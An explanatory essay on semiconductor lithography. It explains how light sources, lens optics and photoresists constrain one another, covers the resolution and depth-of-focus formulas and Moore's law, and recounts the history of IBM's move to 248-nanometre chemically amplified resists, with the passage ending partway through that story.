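# Why chip progress depended on many technologies advancing together: light sources, lenses and photoresists in lithography

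## How circuit patterns are printed, and what the compute trend measures

Lithography is the step of chipmaking that prints the circuit. A chipmaker coats a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive film called a resist, then shines light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The light changes the film's chemistry, a developer washes part of the film away, and the rest serves as a stencil for later steps. Transistors, the electronic switches inside a chip, have shrunk for some six decades largely because engineers kept finding ways to print finer stencils. According to *Photonics aids the march of Moore's Law* (Hogan, 2025), a device held fewer than a thousand transistors in 1968 and as many as 100 billion by early 2025.

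Printing finer patterns took several inventions. The light source, lens, mask and resist had to suit one another, and they came from firms with different skills, such as optics and polymer chemistry.

### One turn of the cycle

The fab, the plant that makes the chips, first deposits a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor on the wafer. The textbook chapter *Overview of Lithography* describes the next steps. The fab treats the surface so that the resist will stick, then puts a little liquid resist on it and spins the wafer. Most of the liquid flies off and the solvent evaporates, leaving a solid film 0.1 to 2 micrometres thick (a micrometre is a thousand nanometres). A short bake makes the film denser.

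The wafer then goes into the exposure tool, the machine that holds the light source, lens, mask and wafer. The tool lines the wafer up with the layers already on it and projects the mask's image onto the resist. The lens shrinks the image, by a factor of four in leading tools. The tool exposes one patch of the wafer, called the exposure field, then shifts the wafer and exposes the next. A stepper lights the whole field at once, while a scanner sweeps a narrow slit of light across it as the mask and wafer move in sync, the mask four times as fast as the wafer.

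Shrinking the image makes masks easier to make, because errors on the mask shrink too. The first commercial stepper, GCA's DSW4800, reduced the image tenfold. But as chips grew, tenfold reduction would have required impractically large masks. A mask 152 millimetres square, with a 10-millimetre border for clamping, covers a field 13.2 millimetres square at tenfold reduction and 33 millimetres square at fourfold. The industry moved to fivefold and then fourfold reduction, which made room for bigger chips but left less tolerance for mask errors.

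After exposure, and often another bake, a developer dissolves the exposed areas of a positive resist or the unexposed areas of a negative one. The fab then uses gases or liquid chemicals to etch the underlying film through the gaps in the resist, leaving the covered areas in place. For some layers, the fab instead fires ions into the silicon through the gaps to change how it conducts. It then strips the remaining resist and repeats the process with the next film.

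A finished chip has dozens of layers, and going from design to production can take more than three months (Li, 2023, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*). Each layer must align with the previous one, so the fab etches marks into the wafer during the first lithography step and uses them to line up every later mask to within nanometres (IEEE, *Semiconductor device manufacture*).

Lithography is worth this difficulty because one exposure can print billions of features at once. In an example from *Overview of Lithography*, a single exposure covers four flash memory chips with 34-nanometre features and prints over 256 billion electrical contacts in about a tenth of a second. When features shrink, the same exposure prints more of them, and the chapter attributes most of the fall in the cost of microelectronics to this rising rate of printing.

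### The parts and their makers

The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon both build exposure tools. Nikon's *Fabricating high-precision, multifunctional semiconductors* describes its machines. ASML has no competitor in tools that use the newest kind of light, but it does not make its own optics. Its *Lenses & mirrors* names the German firm ZEISS as its optical partner since the late 1980s. The "lens" in an exposure tool is a column of dozens of elements, each positioned to within a nanometre. In the best deep-ultraviolet machines, the column is more than 1.2 metres tall and weighs over a tonne.

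Older lithography tools used mercury lamps as their light source. Later ones use excimer lasers, which are pulsed gas lasers that emit ultraviolet light. Cymer, of San Diego, is a leading supplier. *Lasers and Moore's Law* (La Fontaine, 2010), written at Cymer, describes a laser model that fires 6,000 pulses a second.

The light source and lens are components of the lithography tool, while the mask and resist are complements that the chipmaker adds. A mask is a sheet of glass with a layer of chromium, which is patterned using a specialised electron-beam machine called a mask writer. The American firm Etec set the standard for mask writers until Japanese makers such as NuFlare (then part of Toshiba Machine) overtook it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Shorter wavelengths of exposing sources*. Chemical companies such as Fujifilm and JSR supply the resist.

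### Two formulas

How fine a pattern can this system print? Lithographers answer with a short formula:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

Resolution here means the width of the narrowest line in a dense pattern, so a smaller number is better. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k1 sums up everything else: the quality of the resist, the mask, the illumination and the process control.

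The formula comes from diffraction. When light passes through a mask with equal lines and spaces that repeat at a fixed distance, called the pitch, it splits into separate beams, which spread wider as the pitch gets finer. At least two beams must enter the lens and interfere at the wafer to form the pattern. *Depth of Focus*, part of a guide to optical lithography, works through the case of light that strikes the mask head-on. In that case, the outer beams just reach the edge of the lens when the pitch equals wavelength / NA. A line takes up half the pitch, so the narrowest line is 0.5 × wavelength / NA. Engineers replace the 0.5 with k1 when conditions differ.

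k1 can fall below 0.5 if the light strikes the mask at a slant. The straight-through beam can then enter at one edge of the lens and a single diffracted beam at the other. This halves the finest pitch, which is why ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. Getting near that limit takes more than a good resist. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* describes an illuminator with 4,000 separately controlled mirrors to shape the light, and software that distorts the mask pattern so that the printed pattern comes out right.

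The best deep-ultraviolet tools, for example, use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35. Dividing the wavelength by the NA gives about 143 nanometres, and multiplying that by a k1 of 0.27 gives a narrowest line of about 39 nanometres, close to the 38 that ASML quotes.

La Fontaine assigns each term to a part. The source sets the wavelength, the lens sets NA, and the resist process largely decides how low k1 can go. His figures also allow a rough split of the credit. Between the first steppers and the 193-nanometre tools of 2010, the wavelength fell by a factor of 2.3, NA rose from about 0.28 to 1.35, a factor of 4.8, and k1 fell from about 1 to about 0.2, a factor of 5. Multiplied together they make lines some 54 times narrower, and the wavelength, which gives each generation of tools its name, contributed least. (The 0.2 lies below the physical limit because it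 includes double patterning, in which two exposures share the work of printing one layer.)

Sharpness has a price, which the second formula expresses:

depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / NA²

Depth of focus is the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. The wafer's surface, including bumps from earlier layers, has to stay within that range. Depth of focus equals k2 × wavelength / NA², where k2 is a factor less than 1 that, like k1, depends on the process. With light of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, wavelength / NA² is 124 nanometres, so a k2 of 0.5 gives a depth of focus of 62 nanometres. ASML's newest machines raise NA to 0.55, which makes lines 1.7 times narrower but cuts the depth of focus by a factor of 2.8, to about 22 nanometres, because NA is squared in the formula.

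The second formula is less reliable than the first. *Depth of Focus* derives it for small apertures and for dense patterns at the limit of resolution, and it is misleading elsewhere. Mack (2002) pointed out that a shorter wavelength increases the depth of focus for a feature of a given size, although the formula seems to imply the opposite. The diffracted beams spread less, so the image tolerates a larger error in height. Depth decreases when chipmakers use the shorter wavelength to print smaller features, which is why they adopt shorter wavelengths.

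Chipmakers have used five wavelengths in volume production. The dates below for the first four come from La Fontaine and the Japanese museum, and the date for the last comes from ASML.

| Wavelength | Usual name | Light source | Use in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 436 nm | g-line | mercury lamp | steppers of the 1980s |
| 365 nm | i-line | mercury lamp | from the late 1980s or early 1990s |
| 248 nm | KrF, deep ultraviolet (DUV) | krypton fluoride excimer laser | widely from the mid-1990s |
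| 193 nm | ArF, deep ultraviolet (DUV) | argon fluoride excimer laser | widely from about 2003 |
| 13.5 nm | extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | plasma of tin | in high volume by 2022 |

Much of the progress happened without a change in wavelength. The first 248-nanometre steppers printed lines of about 250 nanometres, and later scanners with larger lenses reached 100 nanometres at the same wavelength. According to La Fontaine, engineers usually raise NA and lower k1 until further gains cost too much, and only then change the light.

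### Moore's law and four kinds of growth

Moore's law, the trend that this printing served, originally described the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, set it out in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Adding components spreads the cost of a chip over more of them, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based the forecast on a line through just five data points.

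Moore's law began as a claim about cost as much as about the number of components on a chip. The doubling time later lengthened to two years, and the industry came to treat the "law" as a target. According to ASML's *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (2022), Moore attributed the growth to larger chips, smaller dimensions, and "device and circuit cleverness". Lithography contributes mainly by making the dimensions smaller.

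People who say that computing power, or compute, is growing may mean any of four quantities. Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area, is the one closest to lithography, since lines half as wide make room for four times as many transistors. The names of chip generations don't indicate density, because a name like "2 nanometres", which once would have meant the size of a real feature, is now just a label. Density also differs from the number of transistors in a product, because makers can join several pieces of silicon in one package, as Hogan describes, without printing anything finer.

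Performance per chip is measured in operations per second. It used to rise along with density, because smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power. According to ASML, that link weakened in the mid-2000s, when transistors kept shrinking at the same pace but each step improved performance less. Even so, *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that raw performance per AI chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015. Some of that growth came from designers cutting the precision of the arithmetic from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which does not depend on lithography. Each halving roughly doubles the speed. Epoch AI sees little or no room for further cuts.

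Performance per dollar depends on price as well as technology. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* compares two chips from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. The recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100, after inflation, and does roughly 200 times the work, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Across all the AI chips in its data, Epoch AI finds growth of about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66. But prices include the seller's profit margin, and the average changes when buyers switch chips. The series was almost flat until mid-2024, then rose sharply as buyers shifted their spending to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Neither the flat period nor the rise is a measure of progress in lenses.

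Total compute is the sum over all the chips in the world. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. It counts chips on delivery, which may be some time before a data centre switches them on. The computing power that companies buy each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Performance per dollar rose roughly 1.5 times a year, so the remaining factor of about 1.7 came from higher spending. Total compute can therefore grow quickly for years while density rises slowly, and a slowdown in printing would show up in it late and be hard to distinguish.

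A slowdown in chip technology would eventually show up in the compute trend, because companies can buy chips only as fast as the supply chain makes them, and Epoch AI writes that this chain "scales only as fast as the slowest link". Similarly, ASML notes that a new wavelength needs new machines, light sources, optical materials and resists. A delay in any one of these holds up the others. But the resolution formula has three terms, and for decades engineers who could not improve one of them worked on the other two. It is therefore unclear whether depending on many parts makes progress fragile or resilient.

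## Why light, lens and resist constrain one another

Much of the dependence between the light source, lens and resist follows from physics, so engineers can work out part of it on paper. A dimmer source requires a more sensitive resist, and the glass in the lens determines how narrow the light's range of wavelengths must be. The wavelength rules out most chemicals as resists, and a lens with a large numerical aperture (NA) requires a very flat wafer.

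### Dose, brightness and wafers per hour

A resist needs a certain dose, the light energy per unit area that exposes it properly. Lithographers usually give it in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). The time needed is simple to calculate:

exposure time = dose / light intensity at the wafer

Bakshi's *EUV Source Technology*, a handbook from the mid-2000s, includes a worked example of throughput for a planned extreme-ultraviolet tool. A 300-millimetre wafer holds 89 fields with a total area of 556 square centimetres. Exposing them at a resist dose of 5 mJ/cm² takes 2.8 joules, or 2.9 with a small loss at the edge of each field. The tool delivers 0.321 watts to the wafer, so exposure takes 9 seconds. Moving the wafer takes another 27 seconds, for a total of 36 seconds per wafer, or 100 wafers an hour.

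Exposure time here depends only on the ratio of dose to intensity, so a resist twice as sensitive saves as much time as a source twice as bright. How much that saving matters depends on the other 27 seconds. The table uses the same light intensity as the worked example and varies the dose.

| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Exposure (seconds) | Total time (seconds) | Wafers per hour | Gain from half the dose or twice the light |
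|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 72 | 99 | 36 | 57% |
| 20 | 36 | 63 | 57 | 40% |
| 10 | 18 | 45 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 9 | 36 | 100 | 14% |

With these stages, no source or resist could take the tool past 133 wafers an hour.

Faster stages raise that ceiling. ASML rates its NXE:3400C, an EUV machine from 2019, at 170 or more wafers an hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 135 or more at 30 mJ/cm². If the time spent on other work is the same at both doses, these figures imply that each wafer takes about 11 seconds of exposure at the lower dose and 10 seconds of other work. A later model, the NXE:3800E, prints over 220 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm², compared with 160 for its predecessor. Van Gerven, in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, credits both faster stages and a more efficient source. ASML has since raised the light output of a pre-series machine by two thirds, from 600 to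 1,000 watts, but expects it to print only about 50% more wafers, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

Deep-ultraviolet scanners have the same limit. Semiconductor Digest's *Photolithography using a dual-chamber light source* explains that brighter light lets the stage move the wafer past the slit faster, but only until the stage reaches its top speed. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470*, a current 193-nanometre machine, processes more than 300 wafers an hour, which leaves less than 12 seconds per wafer.

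The optics also affect the exposure time. In Bakshi's example, the source supplies 115 watts, of which about 0.3 per cent reaches the wafer. The six mirrors between mask and wafer each reflect 67.5 per cent of the light, so together they pass less than a tenth of it. Coatings that reflected 70 per cent would deliver 24 per cent more light to the wafer, the same gain as from a source 24 per cent brighter.

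Chemists have had the most room to improve the ratio. In a chemically amplified resist, light releases an acid that catalyses many reactions, so the film needs little light. IBM used such a resist to overcome a roughly thirtyfold shortage of light at 248 nanometres. But a very sensitive film reacts to few photons, and random variation in their number roughens the edges of lines, which is a particular problem in EUV.

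### Colour error and the price of pure light

Glass bends some wavelengths more than others, so a simple lens focuses each colour at a slightly different distance. Camera makers cancel most of this error by combining glasses that spread the colours by different amounts. Few lens materials are available for this in the deep ultraviolet. *Very narrow band KrF laser* (Das and Ershov, 1998), a patent from the laser maker Cymer, named fused silica, a very pure glass, as the only suitable lens material below 300 nanometres. By 2001 lens makers could also use calcium fluoride, a crystal, but according to *Illumination spectrum affects lithographic imaging* (Lalovic and Kroyan, 2001), the two materials spread colours too similarly for a lens made only of them to cancel the error.

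The light therefore has to be almost a single colour. A krypton fluoride laser naturally emits light across a band about 300 picometres wide (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre). According to Das and Ershov, an all-glass lens with an NA above 0.5 needs a band narrower than 1 picometre. On a 248-nanometre tool with an NA of 0.6, Lalovic and Kroyan measured a focus shift of 0.23 micrometres for each picometre of change in wavelength. The depth-of-focus formula, with a k2 of 0.5, gives such a lens a range of about 0.34 micrometres, so a change of one picometre uses up two thirds of it. At that rate, the laser's natural band would spread the focus over some 70 micrometres.

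Smith, Gower and colleagues (1993), in *A 193 nm deep-UV lithography system using a line-narrowed ArF excimer laser*, give a formula for the linewidth, the width of the band of wavelengths, that a one-material lens can accept:

linewidth = (n − 1) × wavelength / (2 × f × (1 + m) × D × NA²)

Here n is the refractive index of the glass, f the focal length, m the magnification, and D the dispersion, which is the change in n per unit of wavelength. The formula allows the spread of wavelengths to shift the focus by wavelength / (2 × NA²). Because NA is squared, a sharper lens needs light with a much narrower spread. Smith and colleagues were building a small research lens with a focal length of 13 millimetres and a field 1 millimetre wide. It could accept a spread of 26 picometres at an NA of 0.30 but only 7 at 0.60. For lenses with large fields, they put the requirement at about 2 picometres.

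Narrowing the laser's band of wavelengths wastes light. Smith and colleagues placed etalons, pairs of parallel reflecting surfaces that pass only certain wavelengths, inside an argon fluoride laser. One etalon left about half of the pulse energy. Two reduced the linewidth to 2 or 3 picometres but left only about 15 per cent of the energy. By the exposure equation, that makes the exposure nearly seven times as long. The choice of glass determines how narrow the band must be, so it also affects how sensitive the resist must be to keep exposures short.

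Das and Ershov found a similar chain of consequences inside the laser. A pulse lasts only 10 to 15 billionths of a second, so the light makes three or four round trips through the optics that narrow its bandwidth before it leaves. They cut the fluorine in the laser gas, which shifted energy to the later part of the pulse, where the light has made more trips. This reduced the laser's power, so they made the output mirror more reflective. Roughly twice as much light then passed through the prisms in the narrowing optics, and the heat distorted them. They replaced the silica prisms with calcium fluoride ones, which conduct heat better, and reached a bandwidth of 0.5 picometres.

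Later designs eased the conflict between purity and power by splitting the work between two chambers. The first makes a weak pulse with a linewidth of 0.25 picometres or less, and the second amplifies it without changing its colour, to a total of 40 to 80 watts. That description, in Semiconductor Digest, comes from an employee of Cymer, which was selling the design, but its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton made similar progress. Laser Focus World's *UV Lasers* reports that Gigaphoton's lasers went from 60 watts at 0.5 picometres to 90 watts at 0.3. (The two firms' figures are not directly comparable, because Cymer measures the width at half the peak intensity and Gigaphoton the band that holds 95 per cent of the energy.)

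A laser's linewidth needs to be stable as well as narrow. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tighter CD Requires Tighter Laser Bandwidth* describes a Cymer laser that holds its linewidth at 0.3 picometres, to within 0.005 picometres. Researchers from Cymer, ASML and the Belgian institute IMEC had found that a 0.1-picometre variation in linewidth changes the size of printed features by about a nanometre.

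A lens designer can avoid much of this by using mirrors, which reflect every colour at the same angle. *193-nm lithography* (Rothschild, Forte and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype tool at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory whose lens combined mirrors and glass. The lens accepted the argon fluoride laser's whole natural band of 500 picometres, so the band didn't need to be narrowed. Mirrors helped less at shorter wavelengths. For light of 157 nanometres, *Review of technology for 157-nm lithography* (Bates, Rothschild and colleagues, 2001) gives bandwidth guidelines of less than 1 picometre for a lens with mirrors, less than 0.5 for a lens of calcium fluoride and barium fluoride, and less than 0.2 for calcium fluoride alone. Adding barium fluoride to a calcium fluoride lens would have made the laser easier to build, but the barium fluoride samples absorbed at least four times as much light as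 the target allowed.

The early patent *Deep-UV lithography* describes a tool that uses colour error to keep the image in focus on an uneven wafer. Its lens is made only of fused silica, so tuning the laser's wavelength shifts the focus.

### A film that light can cross and plasma cannot

Light weakens as it passes through a resist. If too little reaches the bottom, the developer cannot clear the exposed areas of a positive resist. The fraction that gets through a film of thickness d is e^(−αd), where α is the material's absorption coefficient. But the resist must absorb some light, because light that passes straight through causes no chemical change.

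The bottom of a resist film absorbs light in proportion to α × e^(−αd), where α is the absorption coefficient and d is the film's thickness. This absorption is greatest, and the resist fastest, when αd equals 1 and 37 per cent of the light reaches the bottom. *193 nm lithography using a negative acting P(SI-CMS) resist* describes a material tuned to exactly this value, which needed doses of 4 to 20 mJ/cm². Production resists for deep ultraviolet and longer wavelengths let through about 80 per cent, according to Fallica, Stowers and colleagues (2016) in *Dynamic absorption coefficients of chemically amplified resists and nonchemically amplified resists*. The more even exposure gives the printed lines steeper sides but makes the resist slower, because the bottom of a film of the same thickness absorbs only about half as much light as it would at the optimum.

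The film must then survive etching, usually by a plasma, a reactive ionised gas. Bates and colleagues write that at every change of wavelength, chemists had to make the resist more transparent without making it less resistant to the plasma. The novolac resins used at 365 nanometres were too opaque at 248, so chemists turned to polymers based on hydroxystyrene. Those were too opaque at 193, where acrylic polymers replaced them.

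At 193 nanometres, it was hard to make a resist that was both transparent and resistant to plasma. Novolac and hydroxystyrene polymers contain rings of carbon atoms that help them resist plasma, but the rings absorb strongly at this wavelength. Rothschild and colleagues give absorption depths of 30 to 50 nanometres for these polymers, while the films had to be several times thicker. Methacrylates, a family of acrylic polymers, were transparent enough, but an early version etched 2.2 times as fast as novolac, so a film would have to be roughly 2.2 times as thick to give the same protection. Adding cage-shaped groups of carbon atoms reduced the etch rate to 1.4 times that of novolac.

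Resists also had to be sensitive enough to expose quickly. Until shortly before 1996, the only ordinary resist known to work at 193 nanometres was a simple methacrylate that needed an exposure of more than 1,000 mJ/cm². With the light in Bakshi's example, exposing one wafer would take half an hour. Rothschild's group and IBM solved this by combining methacrylates with chemical amplification.

Bates and colleagues describe several limits on the thickness of the resist film. They allow an optical density of at most 0.4, so that at least 40 per cent of the light reaches the bottom. Most of the 25 commercial resists they measured absorbed so much light at 157 nanometres that their films would have to be less than 67 nanometres thick. Lines more than about three times as tall as they are wide tend to collapse, so lines 70 nanometres wide can be at most about 200 nanometres tall. The film must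 also be thick enough to withstand etching. To use the full 200 nanometres, chemists needed a material about a third as absorbent that etched no faster than the resists in use at 248 nanometres. Replacing hydrogen in the polymer with fluorine made it more transparent, but early tests indicated that it also etched faster.

A resist can be opaque if light only has to change its surface. Rothschild and colleagues also worked on top-surface imaging, in which light hardens the surface of an opaque film, a silicon compound soaks into the areas that stayed soft, and an oxygen plasma removes everything the silicon does not protect. They used it to print lines 175 nanometres wide. The method removed the need for a transparent polymer but added two steps, each of which affected the width of the lines.

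EUV resists have the opposite problem of absorbing too little light. They are less than 45 nanometres thick, and Fallica and colleagues note that they may absorb as little as 10 per cent of the EUV light, which is expensive to make. Chemists are now looking for materials that absorb more. In Fallica's measurements, tin oxide resists absorbed three to four times as strongly as the others.

### A sharper lens needs a flatter wafer

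A larger NA reduces the depth of focus because light reaches the wafer at steeper angles. With a k2 of 0.5, the formula gives a depth of focus of 2.8 micrometres for an early stepper with 436-nanometre light and an NA of 0.28. For a later tool with 248-nanometre light and an NA of 0.6, it gives the 0.34 micrometres mentioned above. Rothschild and colleagues tested one of their resists over silicon steps half a micrometre high. These steps would fit easily within the early stepper's depth of focus, but they are taller than the later tool's.

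Chipmakers flattened such steps by chemical-mechanical polishing. A machine presses the wafer face down against a rotating pad wetted with slurry. Chemicals in the slurry soften the surface, and fine grains wear down the high spots. Without this polishing, which is done outside the exposure tool, much of the benefit of a larger NA would have been lost. The exposure tool can help with gentler slopes. ASML's machines measure the height of each wafer before exposure and move the stage to follow it, but the stage cannot follow bumps much smaller than the area being exposed.

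The resist must also fit within the depth of focus. Rothschild and colleagues warned that for features below a quarter of a micrometre, the usual resist film would be about as thick as the depth of focus. A thinner film solves that but gives less protection during etching, so chipmakers often add a tougher layer underneath and transfer the pattern into it first.

Colour error also uses up part of this focus range. The best commercial krypton fluoride lasers that Das and Ershov set out to improve had a linewidth of about 0.8 picometres and a wavelength stable to about 0.25 picometres. At the rate Lalovic and Kroyan measured, those figures correspond to 0.18 and 0.06 micrometres of focus, out of 0.34. These are rough numbers for the finest patterns, and coarser ones tolerate more. Still, they show that laser error and wafer unevenness share a limited range, so reducing one, through a better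 laser or better polishing, leaves more room for the other.

Goossens writes in *The amazing longevity of Moore's Law* that EUV developers are seriously exploring an NA of 0.75. The depth of focus would then shrink to 12 nanometres by the same formula, which is only approximate at such a large aperture.

### Strict requirements and shared budgets

Some of these links are strict requirements. At a wavelength of 193 nanometres, novolac has an absorption depth of 40 nanometres, so about one part in 22,000 of the light reaches the bottom of a film 400 nanometres thick. No plausible laser could make up for that loss. The transmitted light falls exponentially with thickness, so a resist that is somewhat too opaque soon becomes unusable.

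In other cases, engineers can make up for a weak part with a stronger one. Dose, source power and mirror losses are all factors in exposure time, so improving one can offset another, and faster stages can recover time lost elsewhere. Depth of focus allows similar trade-offs. A better laser can also make up for limits in lens material. According to *Performance characteristics of ultranarrow ArF laser for DUV lithography* (1999), lasers with a linewidth of 0.6 picometres required lens makers to use large amounts of calcium fluoride. The crystal was hard to obtain in high quality, and a narrower linewidth reduced the need for it.

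A system of many parts seems resilient where its parts work within budgets and fragile where they must meet strict requirements, but a requirement may be strict only for one design. An all-glass lens needs a laser with a very narrow spectrum, but the lens at Lincoln Laboratory did not. Similarly, a resist that works only at its surface doesn't have to be transparent like an ordinary one. Changing the design has drawbacks too. Bates and colleagues considered all-glass lenses advantageous partly because toolmakers already had the equipment and suppliers to build them.

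These equations can't be used to predict when a source or resist will be ready. The plan in Bakshi's handbook called for EUV production in 2009, with a 115-watt source and a resist that needed 5 mJ/cm². ASML rated its 2019 machine for resists that needed 20 and 30 mJ/cm². At 20 mJ/cm², the tool in the plan would have printed 57 wafers an hour instead of 100. The formula was correct, but the plan was based on a resist at least four times as sensitive as those in ASML's ratings, so brighter sources and faster stages had to make up the lost throughput.

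Bates and colleagues also specified precisely what 157-nanometre lithography needed from its laser, crystals, mask and resist. In 2001 they reported that they had met no "technical show-stoppers" and expected the first full-size exposure tools by 2003, but the industry later abandoned the wavelength.

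## The move to 248 nanometres: a new resist, a new laser and a new lens glass

Unlike 157-nanometre light, 248-nanometre light reached the factory, and chipmakers adopted it in two stages. By 1986 IBM was using it to make memory chips in volume, with mercury lamps and a new kind of resist. Most other chipmakers waited about ten more years, then adopted the same kind of resist together with lasers and fused-silica lenses. The gap between the two stages helps show which of these technologies had to arrive together.

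### A thirtieth of the light

In the late 1970s IBM made its own chips and owned many exposure tools, each of which had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Every three years the industry brought out a memory chip with four times the capacity, and each one needed finer lines, which threatened to make those tools obsolete. *Patterning the World*, a Distillations history that draws on interviews with the people involved, describes how IBM asked in 1977 whether tools bought for the 16-kilobit chip could use a shorter wavelength to print the 64-kilobit chip, or even the 256-kilobit one.

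IBM first moved to an intermediate wavelength, 313 nanometres, which mercury lamps also emit strongly. Grant Willson, an organic chemist who had come to IBM's San Jose laboratory from biochemistry, adapted the standard novolac resist to work at that wavelength. The adapted resist worked with existing tools and spread through IBM's factories within a few years. It also gave the chemists time to work on 248 nanometres.

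For that wavelength IBM was expecting the optical firm PerkinElmer's new machine, the Micralign 500. A filter on its mercury lamp selected light of 365, 313 or 248 nanometres, but the lamp gave only about a thirtieth as much light at 248 as at the other two. With an ordinary resist, each exposure would have taken 30 times as long. IBM eventually ran the machine at 100 wafers an hour, or 36 seconds each. If exposure took 10 of those seconds, an ordinary resist would have needed five minutes, and output would have fallen to about 11 wafers an hour. IBM therefore needed either a lamp 30 times brighter or a resist 30 times more sensitive.

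A brighter lamp would not have fully solved the problem, because novolac also absorbed too much light at 248 nanometres. A 2007 trade article says it absorbed too little, but chemists who worked with the material report the opposite. Seeger (1997), writing from IBM in *Chemically amplified resists for advanced lithography*, says that conventional novolac resists absorb so much at this wavelength that light never reaches the bottom of the film. Rothschild and Ehrlich (1988), in *A review of excimer laser projection lithography*, call them "too strongly absorbing" and name only two that were transparent enough to use. The confusion may have arisen because novolac was also insensitive. A resist can be slow because it absorbs little light or because it absorbs light in the wrong place, and here the resin absorbed much of the light. Rothschild and Ehrlich report that this light apparently linked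 the resin's molecules together, so that the film dissolved two to five times more slowly.

The new resist thus had to absorb less light than novolac and yet respond to it far more strongly.

### A polymer that worked too well

Willson discussed the problem with Jean Fréchet, a polymer chemist from the University of Ottawa who joined his group for a sabbatical at the start of 1979. They settled on a chain reaction, in which one absorbed photon would set off many chemical changes. Fréchet suggested polyphthalaldehyde, a polymer that falls apart at room temperature unless its chains have chemical caps on their ends. If light could break a chain anywhere, the rest should unzip.

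According to the Japan Prize account of the work, some researchers objected that an unstoppable reaction would spread past the edges of the exposed areas, so the resist would gain sensitivity but lose resolution.

Fréchet's sabbatical was too short to finish the work, so at his urging Willson recruited Hiroshi Ito, who knew how to make the polymer and arrived in the summer of 1980. Ito produced a version that tolerated more heat, but only a little of it unzipped when he exposed it to ultraviolet light. Since acid also cuts the chains, he next mixed in a photoacid generator, a compound that releases acid when light strikes it, and half of the polymer unzipped. He then tried a newer generator that releases a much stronger acid, an onium salt that James Crivello of General Electric had invented for hardening epoxy resins. With about a hundredth of the light that conventional lithography used,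 the exposed polymer unzipped completely, turned to vapour and left the wafer bare.

No factory could have used the resist, because the vapour would have contaminated the exposure tool and a polymer that acid destroys gives the wafer little protection during acid etching.

Willson and Ito kept the onium salt but changed the polymer. They started with polyhydroxystyrene, a chemical relative of novolac that Fréchet had worked on earlier. Willson knew from his years in biochemistry about tBOC (tertiary butoxycarbonyl), a group that chemists attach to one part of a molecule to protect it while they work on another, and later remove with acid. Willson and Ito attached tBOC to the polyhydroxystyrene and added the salt, which, like tBOC, had come from outside chip research. The resulting resist was 100 to 200 times more sensitive than conventional resists, according to Distillations, and three to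 seven times as sensitive as IBM needed.

### How the acid multiplies the effect of light

The tBOC resist is mostly polymer, with a little of the onium salt dissolved in it. Each link of the polymer chain has a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) that would let the polymer dissolve in alkaline water, but a tBOC group blocks the hydroxyl and keeps the film insoluble.

During exposure, light splits some of the salt molecules, and these release acid. The polymer hardly changes, so at this stage the circuit pattern exists only as a pattern of acid inside the film.

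The fab then heats the wafer in a post-exposure bake. The heat helps the acid break a tBOC group off the chain, and the group decomposes into gases. This uncovers the hydroxyl and frees the acid to break off another group. *Microlithography*, an SPIE interview on the history of the field, puts the number of repetitions in the hundreds.

According to Distillations, the broken-off fragments generate additional acid, which would make the total grow. In Seeger's account, the acid is an ordinary catalyst. Each reaction gives back the acid it used, so the total stays at what the light produced. This also explains why the critics' fear did not come true. Acid that produced more acid could have spread through the whole film, but a fixed amount reaches only as far as it can travel during the bake.

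After the bake, only the exposed areas of the film have bare hydroxyl groups. An alkaline developer dissolves these areas, which makes the resist positive. An organic solvent dissolves the unexposed areas instead, which makes the same resist negative.

Amplification allowed a resist to be both transparent and fast. If each absorbed photon leads to hundreds of reactions, the film can let most of the light through and still respond. *The development of DUV chemically amplified resists*, from the resist maker Shipley, treats this as a separate benefit.

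The edges also came out sharper than expected. Lithographers measure this with a resist's contrast, or how abruptly the film goes from staying in place to washing away as the dose rises. Seeger gives novolac resists a contrast of 2 to 3 and chemically amplified ones 5 to 10. By the definition in Rothschild and Ehrlich's review, a film with a contrast of 2.5 clears completely at 2.5 times the dose at which it begins to thin. At a contrast of 7, 1.4 times that dose is enough, so the resist can turn a blurred image into a fairly clean line.

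The new chemistry removed a limit set by the lamp, but the fab had to control the bake much more closely. In resists on sale in 1997, a change of one degree Celsius shifted the width of a line by 5 to 20 nanometres. Older resists had been much less sensitive to bake temperature. Seeger estimated that 100-nanometre lines would need hot plates uniform to about a tenth of a degree, which was beyond the specification of hot plates at the time.

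### Why IBM kept the lamp

IBM was also working on a brighter source. *Ultrafast deep UV Lithography with excimer lasers* (Jain, Willson and Lin, March 1982) reported the first lithography with these lasers, at 308 and 248 nanometres. The team, led by Kanti Jain at the San Jose laboratory, printed lines half a micrometre wide about 100 times faster than lamps could. Willson was also developing the resist. The experiment did not test a lens, because the team pressed the mask directly against the wafer.

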